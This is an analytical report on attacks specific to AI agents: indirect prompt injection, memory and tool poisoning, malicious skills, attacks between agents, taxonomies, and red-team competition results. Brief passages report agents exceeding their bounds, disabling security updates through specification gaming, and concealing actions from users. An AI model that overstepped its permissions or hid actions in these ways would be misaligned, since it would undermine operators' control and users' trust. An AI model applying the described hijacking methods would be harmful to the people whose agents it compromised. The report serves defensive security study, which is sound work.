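# Attacks specific to AI agents: what the evidence shows and how to design security while it is thin

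## What counts as an attack specific to AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human direction. Businesses and individuals use agents to write code, answer customers, search the web and handle email. An attacker who can steer an agent can use it for the same tasks, and security researchers have described many ways to steer one. It is much less clear which of these ways criminals and spies use, and whether attackers have developed any methods that work only against agents. Whether they have depends partly on which methods count as specific to agents.

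### What an agent consists of

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send a message by itself. Connecting software, which developers call scaffolding, supplies the model with text, reads its output and carries out any action specified there. A tool is any function an agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as email, a browser, a database or a command line. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the software gives the model in later sessions, and some can start sub-agents to handle part of a job. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance of May 2026 from six security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists much the same components. The agencies say agents differ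 from earlier uses of language models in working towards a loosely specified objective and making their own long-term plans.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to check a printing firm's invoice against the order and, if they match, schedule the payment and tell the firm.

1. The software assembles a text for the model. It contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some notes from memory and the manager's request.
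2. The model's output is a request to search the mailbox. The software runs the search with the manager's own access rights and adds the email it finds to the text. Somebody at the printing firm wrote that email.
3. The invoice is a long attachment, so the model's next output hands it to a sub-agent, which returns the total, the list of items and the firm's account number.
4. The software fetches the order from the company's database, again at the model's request. The figures match.
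5. The software schedules the payment and sends a short reply to the firm.
6. The software saves a note with the firm's account number. Next month's run will begin with that note already in the text.

Text from outside the company entered at steps 2 and 3. Step 5 changed something in the world, and step 6 changed what the model will receive next month. The whole sequence of inputs, reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses is the agent's trajectory. To investigate an incident in a simpler AI system, one input and its output may be enough. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to report security incidents involving agents, argues that investigators of agents need the trajectory, because prompts and data that look innocuous may become an attack only as the agent reasons.

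### How an outsider gets in

The model receives the manager's request and the printing firm's email as parts of one text. Developers label the parts and train models to give some of them priority over others. This helps, but the priority is a learned tendency that nothing in the model guarantees. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the system reads during a task, such as a web page or an email, and the user may never see them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

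How much an attacker gains this way depends on what the agent has permission to do. Long before language models existed, computer scientists called the underlying problem a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program that is induced to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation puts an agent in charge of procurement and, to reduce friction, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because every action ran under a trusted identity. In a simpler scenario, an insider outside the IT staff asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both. The agencies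 invented these scenarios as illustrations, so neither is evidence that such an attack has happened.

Different records establish different things about attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues use an international standard's definition of an attack, which is an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to gain access to it or use it without authorisation. The attempt need not succeed. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, has the entry CVE-2025-32711, which establishes that the flaw existed but not whether any criminal used it. An attack pattern is a method that recurs across attackers or victims and can be described well enough for others to recognise it and defend against it. Getting from a single case to a pattern is hard with agents, and Pustozerova and colleagues list as an open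 research problem how to tell whether an incident or a vulnerability generalises. Threat intelligence is evidence about what real attackers do, to whom, how and why, organised so that defenders can use it, and a field with many CVEs can still have very little of it.

### Attacks on agents, attacks with agents, and agents that stray

Much reporting on "AI attacks" mixes attacks on agents with attacks that people carry out using agents. In the second kind, the agent is the attacker's tool, and the victim may not have any AI at all. The two kinds need different defences and leave different traces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separated them in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), where it asked respondents to leave out the misuse of agents for cyberattacks.

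One incident can still involve both. An attacker may hijack a company's agent, which is an attack on the agent, and then use the agent's legitimate access to steal data or switch off defences.

Agents can also do damage without any attacker. Three US bodies, NIST, NSA and CISA, addressed this in October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the current official term for AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a presidential order in September told all departments to adopt it. *Key Practices* defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A footnote excludes prompt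 injection, since an agent that follows injected text has received an instruction, though from the wrong person.

By this rule, the recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended bounds and got into outside systems were not attacks on agents. Pustozerova and colleagues likewise distinguish such cases from the security incidents they study. In January, NIST asked more broadly, including about uncompromised models that threaten security through "specification gaming", which means meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. The six agencies give the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. That is a serious fault, but looking for an attacker will not reveal its cause.

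### A three-way test

For the attacks that remain, it helps to ask how much of the agent the attacker needed.

An ordinary attack on an agent is one that would work on any software. If a thief finds an agent's carelessly stored access key and uses it to log in to a payment system, that is an ordinary attack.

A model attack works on a language model whether or not the model has tools, though tools may worsen its effects. For example, if hidden text in a supplier's brochure makes a model praise the supplier in its summary, the same text would work on a chatbot whose user had pasted in the brochure.

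An attack is specific to AI agents if it depends on autonomy, multi-step planning, tool use, persistent memory or delegation. For example, someone could get a false account number into the notes of the invoice agent described above, and a month later the agent could send money to that account in a session with no hostile input. This attack, called memory poisoning, plants false or hostile content in an agent's stored memory so that it affects later sessions. It cannot work on a model that keeps no memory between conversations.

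Indirect prompt injection is hard to classify, and its classification matters because so much of the discussion of agent security concerns it. For example, hidden text in an email might cause an agent to forward confidential files. The text reaches the model in the same way as in the brochure example, which makes this a model attack with worse effects. But the theft would be impossible without a mail tool, so one could also call it agent-specific. The stricter reading is preferable. Under it, an attack is agent-specific only if its method exploits something that a bare model lacks, such as a memory that outlasts the session, the description of a tool, or the trust that one agent places in another's output. Under the looser reading, almost every injection against an agent would be agent-specific by definition, and one could conclude that attackers had developed new methods without having observed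 any.

A real incident may also combine steps of different kinds. In the procurement scenario, the break-in at the minor tool could be ordinary, while the spread of damage through other agents that trust the first agent depends on delegation. Classifying each step is then more informative than giving the whole incident a single label.

The boundary between agents and other AI systems is not sharp. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a Washington think tank's response to NIST's request, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) compare agents with a "pure" chatbot, which returns an answer that a person must read and act on. An agent acts on its own, takes in further material as it works, may store context across sessions and may pass its output to other agents. Each of these differences gives an attacker another opening. But Hayum and colleagues acknowledge in their footnotes that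 a chatbot with web search or memory has potentially crossed the boundary, and popular chatbots now have both. Pustozerova and colleagues, who write about incident reporting, reach a similar view. They find that agents differ from other AI systems in having trajectories, wider capabilities and sometimes several models, but that none of these differences is "strictly unique" to agents, though each is considerably more pronounced in them. The three-way test still works because it depends on the property the attacker exploited, not on what the vendor calls the product. Under this test, a chatbot with lasting memory counts as an agent to the extent that it is open to memory poisoning.

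### The question as official bodies have put it

In its January 2026 request, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked about risks that arise from the machine-learning model inside an agent. It set aside risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login mechanisms. The risks it asked about include hostile data in training or in use, backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately built into a model), and misbehaviour by uncompromised models. CAISI asked which threats are unique to agents, "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems", and how the threats had changed and were likely to evolve. It put both questions on a short list for respondents who lacked the time to answer everything.

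The first of these questions compares agents with traditional software, not with language models. Indirect prompt injection is therefore a valid answer, even though it is not specific to agents in the stricter sense.

The six agencies came closer to the stricter question in May, when they wrote that threat intelligence for agentic AI is "still evolving". They said existing frameworks focus on the flaws of language models, and named two examples. These are a 2025 list of top risks from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI from the research organisation MITRE. They also said industry reports focus on the misuse of AI platforms. The agencies concluded that, as a result, some attack routes unique to agents "may not be fully captured or addressed".

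The second reason is stronger. The agencies' reading list includes a newer OWASP list, for 2026, on agentic applications, so frameworks had already begun to catch up. But frameworks describe what attackers might do, and defenders lack evidence of what attackers actually do. That lack of evidence does not show whether such attacks are under way, because defenders would lack it whether attackers had no agent-specific methods or had methods that nobody had noticed.

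In *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, NIST's centre promised that the responses would inform voluntary guidelines and its own research. In May it published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to the summary, respondents widely agreed that agents present novel security threats, that worries about security hold back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

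*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a think-tank survey of the same filings, counts over 80 substantive comments and describes indirect prompt injection as the consensus top threat. It also finds that respondents treat agents as "categorically different" from both traditional software and chatbots, often because agents combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, persistent memory and multi-step action at machine speed. This can be reconciled with Pustozerova and colleagues, since each trait may differ only in degree while the combination still deserves separate treatment. The Cybersecurity Coalition, which speaks for companies that use and secure agents, did not go as far as other respondents and called agentic AI "an evolution of AI", according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic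 AI*.

Agreement among respondents is weak evidence about attackers, because many respondents sell agents or products to secure them. Wallsten and Oh Lam observe that several are promoting their own designs for agent identity as the foundation of a standard. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of developers, called the field "still nascent" and said agents are hard to evaluate for vulnerabilities in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026).

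Hayum and colleagues were asked how threats to AI agents will evolve, but their answer is mostly a forecast of danger from agents, which shows how easily the two are confused. They point to OpenClaw, software that became popular in late January 2026 and lets an agent keep running and acting on a user's behalf. They expect agents before long that can persist with no human owner, and conclude that operators must harden their systems against such agents. Their recommendation that CAISI form partnerships with platforms like OpenClaw to study how agents behave in real deployments is more relevant to the question.

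CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name under which it co-wrote the October practices on control incidents. In November, NIST released a draft that bears more directly on attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) sorts attacks by the stage in a system's life when they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a bulletin of 9 November, NIST (2026) described the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and pointed out a new index of such attacks. It said it based the draft on an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and its own research, but did not mention the responses to the January request. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

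## What threat models say could be attacked

A threat model is a structured account of how someone could attack a system. It covers where hostile input can enter, what it can reach and what harm may follow. Analysts derive it mainly from the system's design, so they can produce one before anyone has attacked the system. Several groups have done this for AI agents, which makes it easier to judge how much of the danger comes from the features that make a system an agent.

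### What each feature opens up

An autonomous system acts on what it reads without a person in between. Threat models often classify goal hijacking as an attack on this autonomy. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines it as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decision path. If the attacker uses injected text, this is still an attack on the model, and autonomy only lets it run further before anyone notices. A few attacks do need autonomy. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a September 2026 survey by Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, describes inputs that make an agent replan and call tools repeatedly until it has used up its time or budget. A model on its own can also overthink a question, but it stops once it has answered.

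An agent that plans breaks a goal into steps, and many safety checks look at one step at a time. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a November review that catalogues 284 attacks, describes attackers who redirect a legitimate task through steps that each look valid but together produce a malicious outcome. Baek and colleagues make the same point about permissions. The invoice agent in the previous section is allowed to read the mailbox, summarise what it finds and write to suppliers, and using those three permissions in the wrong sequence leaks information. These attacks are specific to agents because a model that produces a single answer has no plan for an attacker to redirect.

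An agent chooses among its tools by reading their descriptions, which the tools' suppliers write. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides hostile instructions or behaviour in a tool, or in its description, that an agent will trust. The description need not contain code or even an instruction, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. In a variant that researchers call a rug pull, the tool behaves well during inspection and changes after deployment. Tool poisoning passes the test for agent-specific attacks because a bare model has no tools to choose from.

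Other attacks that involve tools are not specific to agents. Hiding instructions in a web page that a tool returns is indirect prompt injection, which is a model attack under the stricter reading. If the software passes the model's output to a command line without checking it, an attacker may be able to run commands on the machine. The route through the model is new, but web developers have had to guard against the same flaw for decades.

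An attacker who plants false information in an agent's memory no longer has to be present when the damage happens. This attack, called memory poisoning, is specific to agents, and the case of the invoice agent's notes is an example. Baek and colleagues add that an agent may reinforce a false belief by retrieving it repeatedly, and that a compromised agent may write to a shared store and so contaminate agents that had no contact with the attacker. The literature usually groups memory poisoning with attacks on retrieval, the process by which software looks up documents in a collection and adds them to the model's input. A false document planted in such a collection can also mislead a plain question-answering chatbot, so planting one is a model attack unless the agent itself writes to the collection and relies on it later.

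Delegation lets one agent's output become another agent's instruction or evidence. How far a compromise spreads depends on how the agents are arranged. Baek and colleagues explain that in a hierarchy, whoever controls the supervising agent can influence all the agents below it, while in a pipeline, a compromise at one stage carries into the later stages. When agents debate or vote as equals, a malicious minority can bias the result, or several agents can stage a false consensus. All of these attacks need more than one agent, so they count as specific to agents. Stealing an agent's access key to impersonate it does not count, even though threat models usually list impersonation under the same heading.

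Third-party skills and integrations create a slightly different form of the software supply chain problem. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that equips an agent for some task. An attacker can put malicious code in the scripts or publish a package under a name close to that of a trusted one, and both are ordinary attacks. An attacker can also write malicious instructions, in a skill file that may read like documentation and contain nothing a virus scanner would recognise. This attack is agent-specific because it works only when an agent trusts the skill to guide its actions.

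### A catalogue of 284 attacks

Truong-Le and colleagues collected 186 candidate sources up to July 2026 and kept 98, including journal papers, preprints, security advisories and incident reports. They broke these down into "atomic attacks". Two observations count as different attacks if they differ in causal mechanism, in the part of the system attacked, or in an essential step such as how the hostile content gets in. A change of wording, target model or objective does not make a new attack, so malicious instructions in an email and in a web page can count as the same attack.

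The review then sorted each attack into one of eight classes by its decisive mechanism. The last column below gives the result of the three-way test, which is not part of the review.

| Class | Attacks | Share | Papers | Under the three-way test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and the action layer | 70 | 24.6% | 21 | Mostly agent-specific |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 20.1% | 38 | Model attacks with worse effects |
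| Skills and supply chain | 51 | 18.0% | 17 | Mixed: hostile code is ordinary, hostile instructions are agent-specific |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | 12.0% | 21 | Mixed: depends on whether the agent's own memory carries the attack |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | 8.5% | 10 | Mixed: old flaws reached through a model |
| Backdoors with triggers | 19 | 6.7% | 14 | Mixed: model attacks if in the model, otherwise often agent-specific |
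| Attacks between agents | 18 | 6.3% | 12 | Agent-specific |
| Goals, tasks and planning | 11 | 3.9% | 4 | Agent-specific |

By this rough sorting, 99 of the 284 attacks (35%) are in classes that are wholly or mostly agent-specific, 57 (20%) are in the class of model attacks, and 128 (45%) are in classes that mix kinds. No class is purely ordinary because Truong-Le and colleagues accepted a source only if its attack affected an agent's behaviour or was meant to. Thefts that only happened to hit an agent were therefore unlikely to be included.

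Truong-Le and colleagues warn that the shares reflect representation in the literature, not how common or severe the attacks are in the real world. Each attack counts as one, whether someone observed it in use, researchers staged it, or it exists only on paper. The shares also depend on how the searches were designed. The search for attacks between agents contributed 4 sources and the search for skills and supply chains contributed 19, so a larger supply-chain class is to be expected. Some topics are also easier to divide into separate attacks. The tool class has 70 attacks from 21 papers, while the prompt-injection class has 57 from 38, the most papers of any class.

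Even the total is uncertain, because it was hard to decide what counts as one attack. Two coders went through the sources independently, and one recorded 280 attacks and the other 251. Of their 367 distinct records, only 164 appeared on both lists. When both had recorded and classified the same attack, they chose the same class 79% of the time, which is respectable. A third step, adjudication, settled the total at 284, but another team could reasonably have arrived at 200 or 350.

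The review's seven recurring patterns are more useful than its totals because they describe how the attacks work. The most basic pattern, confusing instructions with data, is involved in 56 of the 57 prompt-injection attacks. The most distinctive is delayed activation. In 31 of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval, nothing happens until the agent recalls the planted content, so a test of a single exchange would miss them. A related pattern is persistence across sessions, and 15 of the same 34 attacks aim for lasting control. Metadata, such as tool descriptions and registry entries, is a separate attack surface. The most common pairing that Truong-Le and colleagues list, with 33 attacks, is hostile text in a tool's description that takes effect when the agent selects or calls the tool.

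The remaining patterns concern consequences and defences. Attackers abuse an agent's capabilities to cause side effects, and 52 of the 70 tool attacks seek an unauthorised action. Parts that seem benign by themselves can also cause harm when combined, and harm can spread from agent to agent. Defences that rely on a single layer fail easily. A prompt filter may miss a paraphrased instruction, and a code scanner may miss an instruction written in plain English.

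Some of the percentages behind these patterns are nearly circular, as Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge. All 18 attacks between agents involve propagation from one agent to another, but an attack qualified for that class only if interaction or propagation between agents was central to it. The figure for delayed activation in memory attacks is also partly circular, because an attack that depends on stored content will naturally take effect when the agent retrieves it.

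### Sorting attacks along several dimensions

Putting each attack in one class makes it possible to count them, at the price of hiding how an attack moves through a system. Baek and colleagues chose the opposite compromise. From 66 studies published between 2022 and 2026 they drew up 32 families of threat, and described each by four sets of labels:

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the surface affected, such as the agent's goals, reasoning, memory or tools. B is the boundary the hostile influence crosses, such as the one between agent and human or between agent and tool. P is the security property the attack violates. These properties include traditional ones, such as confidentiality and availability, and newer ones, such as goal integrity, which means that the agent still pursues the objective someone authorised. A is the architecture in which researchers have tested the threat, from a single agent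 to a network whose members change as it works.

An attack can carry several labels in each set. For instance, poisoned memory that several agents share affects the memory surface, crosses the boundary between agents and violates the integrity of stored knowledge. A forged message between agents crosses the same boundary but affects reasoning. A defender who watched only the boundary would treat the two attacks alike, although the remedy for poisoned memory is to clean a database and the remedy for forged messages is to authenticate them. The representation does not encode the order of events, an acknowledged limitation that matters considerably for attacks that rely on delay. The lifecycle in Truong-Le and colleagues supplies that order, from insertion through activation to recovery.

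The two works agree on the main points of attack and differ most on what else to include. Baek and colleagues include specification gaming and models that conceal misaligned behaviour, where an attacker can induce or exploit them. They also include the manipulation of human overseers, for instance by overwhelming them with alerts and approval requests. Their taxonomy covers infrastructure too, including sandbox escapes and stolen credentials, even though both can happen to any software.

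Their rule for including studies resembles the looser reading of "agent-specific" set out earlier. They excluded language-model research that had no agent-specific mechanism or consequence. They therefore left out jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions) that could merely be applied to an agent, but included those that researchers had evaluated through an agent's tools or memory. Including studies by consequence brings in many attacks on models, so the 32 families are not all new methods of attacking agents.

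The architecture labels show that researchers have tested these ideas unevenly. Tool poisoning, tool impersonation and the manipulation of tool descriptions are labelled only for single agents. None of the reviewed studies tested these attacks on groups of agents, so the labels don't show that groups are safe from them.

### Have the security frameworks caught up?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners complained in May 2026 that existing frameworks centre on the flaws of language models. By then, OWASP had been publishing on agents for more than a year. It released a taxonomy of threats to agents in February 2025 and followed it with a guide to threat modelling, according to its announcement of 9 December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

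The ten categories of the newer list correspond closely to the features of agents. The first six are agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, and the poisoning of memory and context. The next two, insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, concern groups of agents. In a cascading failure, a false signal passes through an automated process and does more damage as it goes. The ninth is the exploitation of human trust, where a polished explanation leads someone to approve a harmful action. The tenth, rogue agents, covers concealment and self-directed action and does not require an attacker.

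Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that "these are not theoretical risks", and they give a named example for six of the ten categories. The four without one are identity abuse, human trust, and the two that depend on groups of agents, which are communication between agents and cascading failures. Two of the examples are not evidence of an attacker at work. For goal hijack they cite EchoLeak, which is a vulnerability, and for rogue agents they cite an incident at the software company Replit, which they present as misalignment.

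MITRE's ATLAS began with attacks on machine-learning models and has moved towards agents more gradually. It borrows its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's much larger catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks, and is organised by tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve) and techniques (how). MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, on the first release to focus on them. That release added 14 techniques and sub-techniques, including context poisoning, which means manipulating the material an agent's model works from. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists others from autumn 2025, such as searching an agent's configuration for credentials or tool definitions, and smuggling data out through the agent's own tool calls.

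The catalogue has kept growing. In February, Sundar (2026) announced in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that MITRE had mapped incidents involving OpenClaw to the catalogue and looked for the techniques attackers depend on most. By 6 May, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, the latest phase of work had added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, though not all of them concern agents. MITRE had also moved to monthly releases and introduced a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, the late May release contained 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies.

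The complaint was therefore already partly out of date when the agencies made it. It also conflicts with their own guidance, since some pages earlier the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both OWASP's project and ATLAS as up-to-date taxonomies of risks to agents. Hamin's November draft for NIST, which aims to give the whole field a common vocabulary, narrows the gap further.

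ATLAS still has some gaps in its coverage of agents. Fourteen of its 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, and the other two cover access to a model and preparation for attacking one. None is specific to agents. Akto, another security vendor, pointed out that ATLAS had no technique named for MCP and spread the relevant risks over broader entries about tools. Vendors have an interest in finding gaps, but this one matters in practice because a defender who looks up a poisoned MCP server must guess which entry applies.

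Adding techniques to a catalogue does not make it threat intelligence. An ATLAS technique can rest on published research alone, and the case studies include Microsoft's exercise against its own systems. ATT&CK is closer to what the agencies wanted because it records attackers as well as methods. Version 20, released in October 2026, covers 182 groups and 61 campaigns (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news report, notes that this version added prompt injection and the removal of data through AI agents. Their inclusion in the general catalogue suggests that MITRE now regards them as part of mainstream security, although the data-removal technique could involve an attacker's own agent as easily as a hijacked one.

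### The procurement agent, stage by stage

The procurement scenario from the previous section is a good test of this sorting, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote it for their guidance to illustrate risks specific to agents.

1. The organisation gives the agent broad access and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. This is a mistake in configuration and not yet an attack. Organisations make it with every kind of software.
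2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and stop questioning it. Again nobody has attacked, but this is the one precondition that requires agents to delegate to each other.
3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the workflow. The agencies do not specify how. A stolen password or an unpatched flaw would make this stage ordinary. It would be agent-specific if the attacker had instead poisoned the tool's description so that the agent selected it.
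4. The attacker uses the tool to exploit the agent's privileges through carefully crafted requests. If the requests are text that the model mistakes for legitimate instructions, this is a model attack whose effects the tools make worse. If the tool simply holds the agent's credentials and the attacker uses them directly, it is ordinary, and the model plays no part.
5. The agent alters contracts and approves payments. These are the effects of stage 4 and take its label. No further method is necessary, because the permissions allow both actions.
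6. Other agents accept the altered contracts as genuine and act on them. This stage is agent-specific, since it exploits the trust that one agent places in another's output. The agencies set up that trust but leave its abuse implicit.
7. The audit logs look normal because everything happened under a trusted identity. Any misused service account produces the same result, so the difficulty is an ordinary one.

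On the most natural reading, the attacker can steal the money without any agent-specific step. Stage 6 increases the damage, but only after the payments have gone through. The scenario would work nearly as well against a conventional approval program with the same excessive permissions, except at stage 4. There, the attacker would have to find a request that fits the program's fixed format and rules, whereas an agent accepts ordinary language and uses its judgement, so the attacker has to persuade it.

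### New attacks, or old ones in a new place?

An attack can require an agent without being a new kind of attack. Tool poisoning, for example, requires an agent but could still be an old technique used in a new setting.

The argument that attacks on agents are new is strongest when no component is faulty and no permission is wrong, because traditional security analysis looks for a weak part. In another of the agencies' scenarios, agents hand vague subtasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, accept each other's invented results as true, and then pick a malicious tool whose instructions spread through the group. The agencies attribute the failure to the system's interconnected structure and autonomous behaviour rather than to any single bug. Similarly, a plan can consist entirely of permitted steps and still produce an outcome that isn't permitted. Inspecting each part will not reveal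 attacks like these, because they exist only in how the parts combine.

Huang (2025), a security consultant, argues in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* that established threat modelling methods were not built for AI agents. Analysts using STRIDE, a Microsoft method, look for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Huang says STRIDE is poorly suited to modelling autonomous behaviour and does not explicitly cover interactions among many agents. His alternative, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the marketplace where agents meet, and analysts look for threats within each layer and between them. Language itself has also become a means of attack. A code scanner would classify a malicious tool description as harmless, because the description takes effect only when a model reads it.

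Sceptics can answer that most of these attacks have a long history. The agencies themselves say that their procurement scenario centres on an old problem, the confused deputy. Delayed activation is how logic bombs work, which are pieces of malicious code that wait for a date or an event. Software packages had misleading names before tools did. Since the early 1980s, engineers of distributed systems have studied participants that tell different lies to different peers, and Baek and colleagues borrow their term, "Byzantine", for agents that do so. Auditors also know that permitted steps can add up to a crime, which is why they do not let the same clerk create a supplier and pay it.

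The frameworks partly support this view. Most of the tactics in ATLAS are also in ATT&CK, and MITRE says that the ATLAS technique "AI Agent Tool Invocation" is a renamed older entry, "LLM Plugin Compromise". Huang's layers include many ordinary infrastructure threats, such as compromised software images and attacks that overload a server, and Huang grants that STRIDE is a good starting point. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to treat agent security as part of cybersecurity, not as a separate discipline, because autonomy and complexity can amplify conventional risks.

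Much of the disagreement about whether these attacks are new comes from classifying them differently. Nearly all have precedents when classified by the underlying weakness, but several are new when classified by what a defender has to examine, because the evidence lies in a sequence of steps, in a note from an earlier session or in the traffic between agents.

The standard remedy for a confused deputy is to check that whoever made each request has the authority to make it. Conventional software can do this because it can track which channel a request came through. With an agent, the manager's request and the supplier's email have been merged into one text by the time the model requests a payment, so the software may be unable to tell whose request it is carrying out. The principle still applies, but the check has to move from the model to the software around it.

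For most of the 284 attacks, then, the older description is more useful, because it points to existing remedies that need adapting. It fits least well for the 63 attacks in the classes that depend on memory, planning or several agents. One example is the poisoned note in the invoice agent's memory. The agent's permissions are all correct when it pays the wrong account, so least privilege (giving a system only the access its present task needs) does not help. Companies do have a defence against a similar attack, in which a fraudster emails the accounts department with new bank details. A clerk telephones the supplier before changing anything, and the same rule would protect the agent. But if that check failed, an investigator would have to know to look at what the agent had read a month before.

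## What controlled experiments have shown

Controlled experiments show which attacks work against the systems researchers chose, under the conditions they set. Most experiments on agents report an attack success rate, usually the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. These rates are hard to compare because researchers differ in what they let the attacker know, how many tries they allow and what they count as a success.

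### Hijacking agents with injected text

Much of the experimental work concerns indirect prompt injection. Many researchers use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent uses simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. Each test pairs an ordinary task with an instruction hidden in data that a tool returns. The software then checks whether the agent followed the hidden instruction.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, ran the AgentDojo benchmark on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmark's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers, who attack a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses, then developed new attacks, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The agent was the same throughout,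 so the increases came from the attackers' effort.

The attacker's effort matters as much when the agent has defences. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues adapted their attacks to eight defences and got past all of them, with success rates consistently above 50%. Testing with a fixed set of attack texts measures resistance only to those texts, which is why *AutoPI* (2026) reports how attack success varies with the number of attempts allowed.

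Public competitions bring in many attackers with different ideas. In one that Gal, Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Over 60,000 attacks, about 3%, led an agent to break its rules, for example by giving access to private data or making an illicit payment.

Gray Swan, the company that hosted that competition, later ran another with the UK's AI Security Institute and several leading developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Each scenario began with an agent partway through a task, and the attacker controlled part of one item the agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page. To succeed, the attacker usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its reply to the user. In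 one scenario, the attacker had to make an assistant checking for urgent email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. Under the stricter reading set out earlier, these attacks count as model attacks.

The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

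The two measures are connected. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.5%, that comes to 39% after 100 attempts and 92% after 500. Opus 4.5 faced about 325 attempts per scenario on average. At that number, the formula predicts that roughly 80% of scenarios would be hijacked at least once, but only 35% were. Participants spread their efforts unevenly, which may explain part of the gap. The gap also suggests that some tasks are much easier to hijack than others, and for those tasks an average of 0.5% understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

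The success rate also depends on how success is defined. The 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro counts only attempts in which the model carried out the harmful action and its final reply passed the concealment test. Counting every attempt in which it carried out the action would raise the rate to about 16%. On AgentDojo, *Render Before Reading* (2026) distinguishes a strict definition from a relaxed one. If an agent tries to send the attacker money but gets the account number wrong, the attack succeeds only under the relaxed definition.

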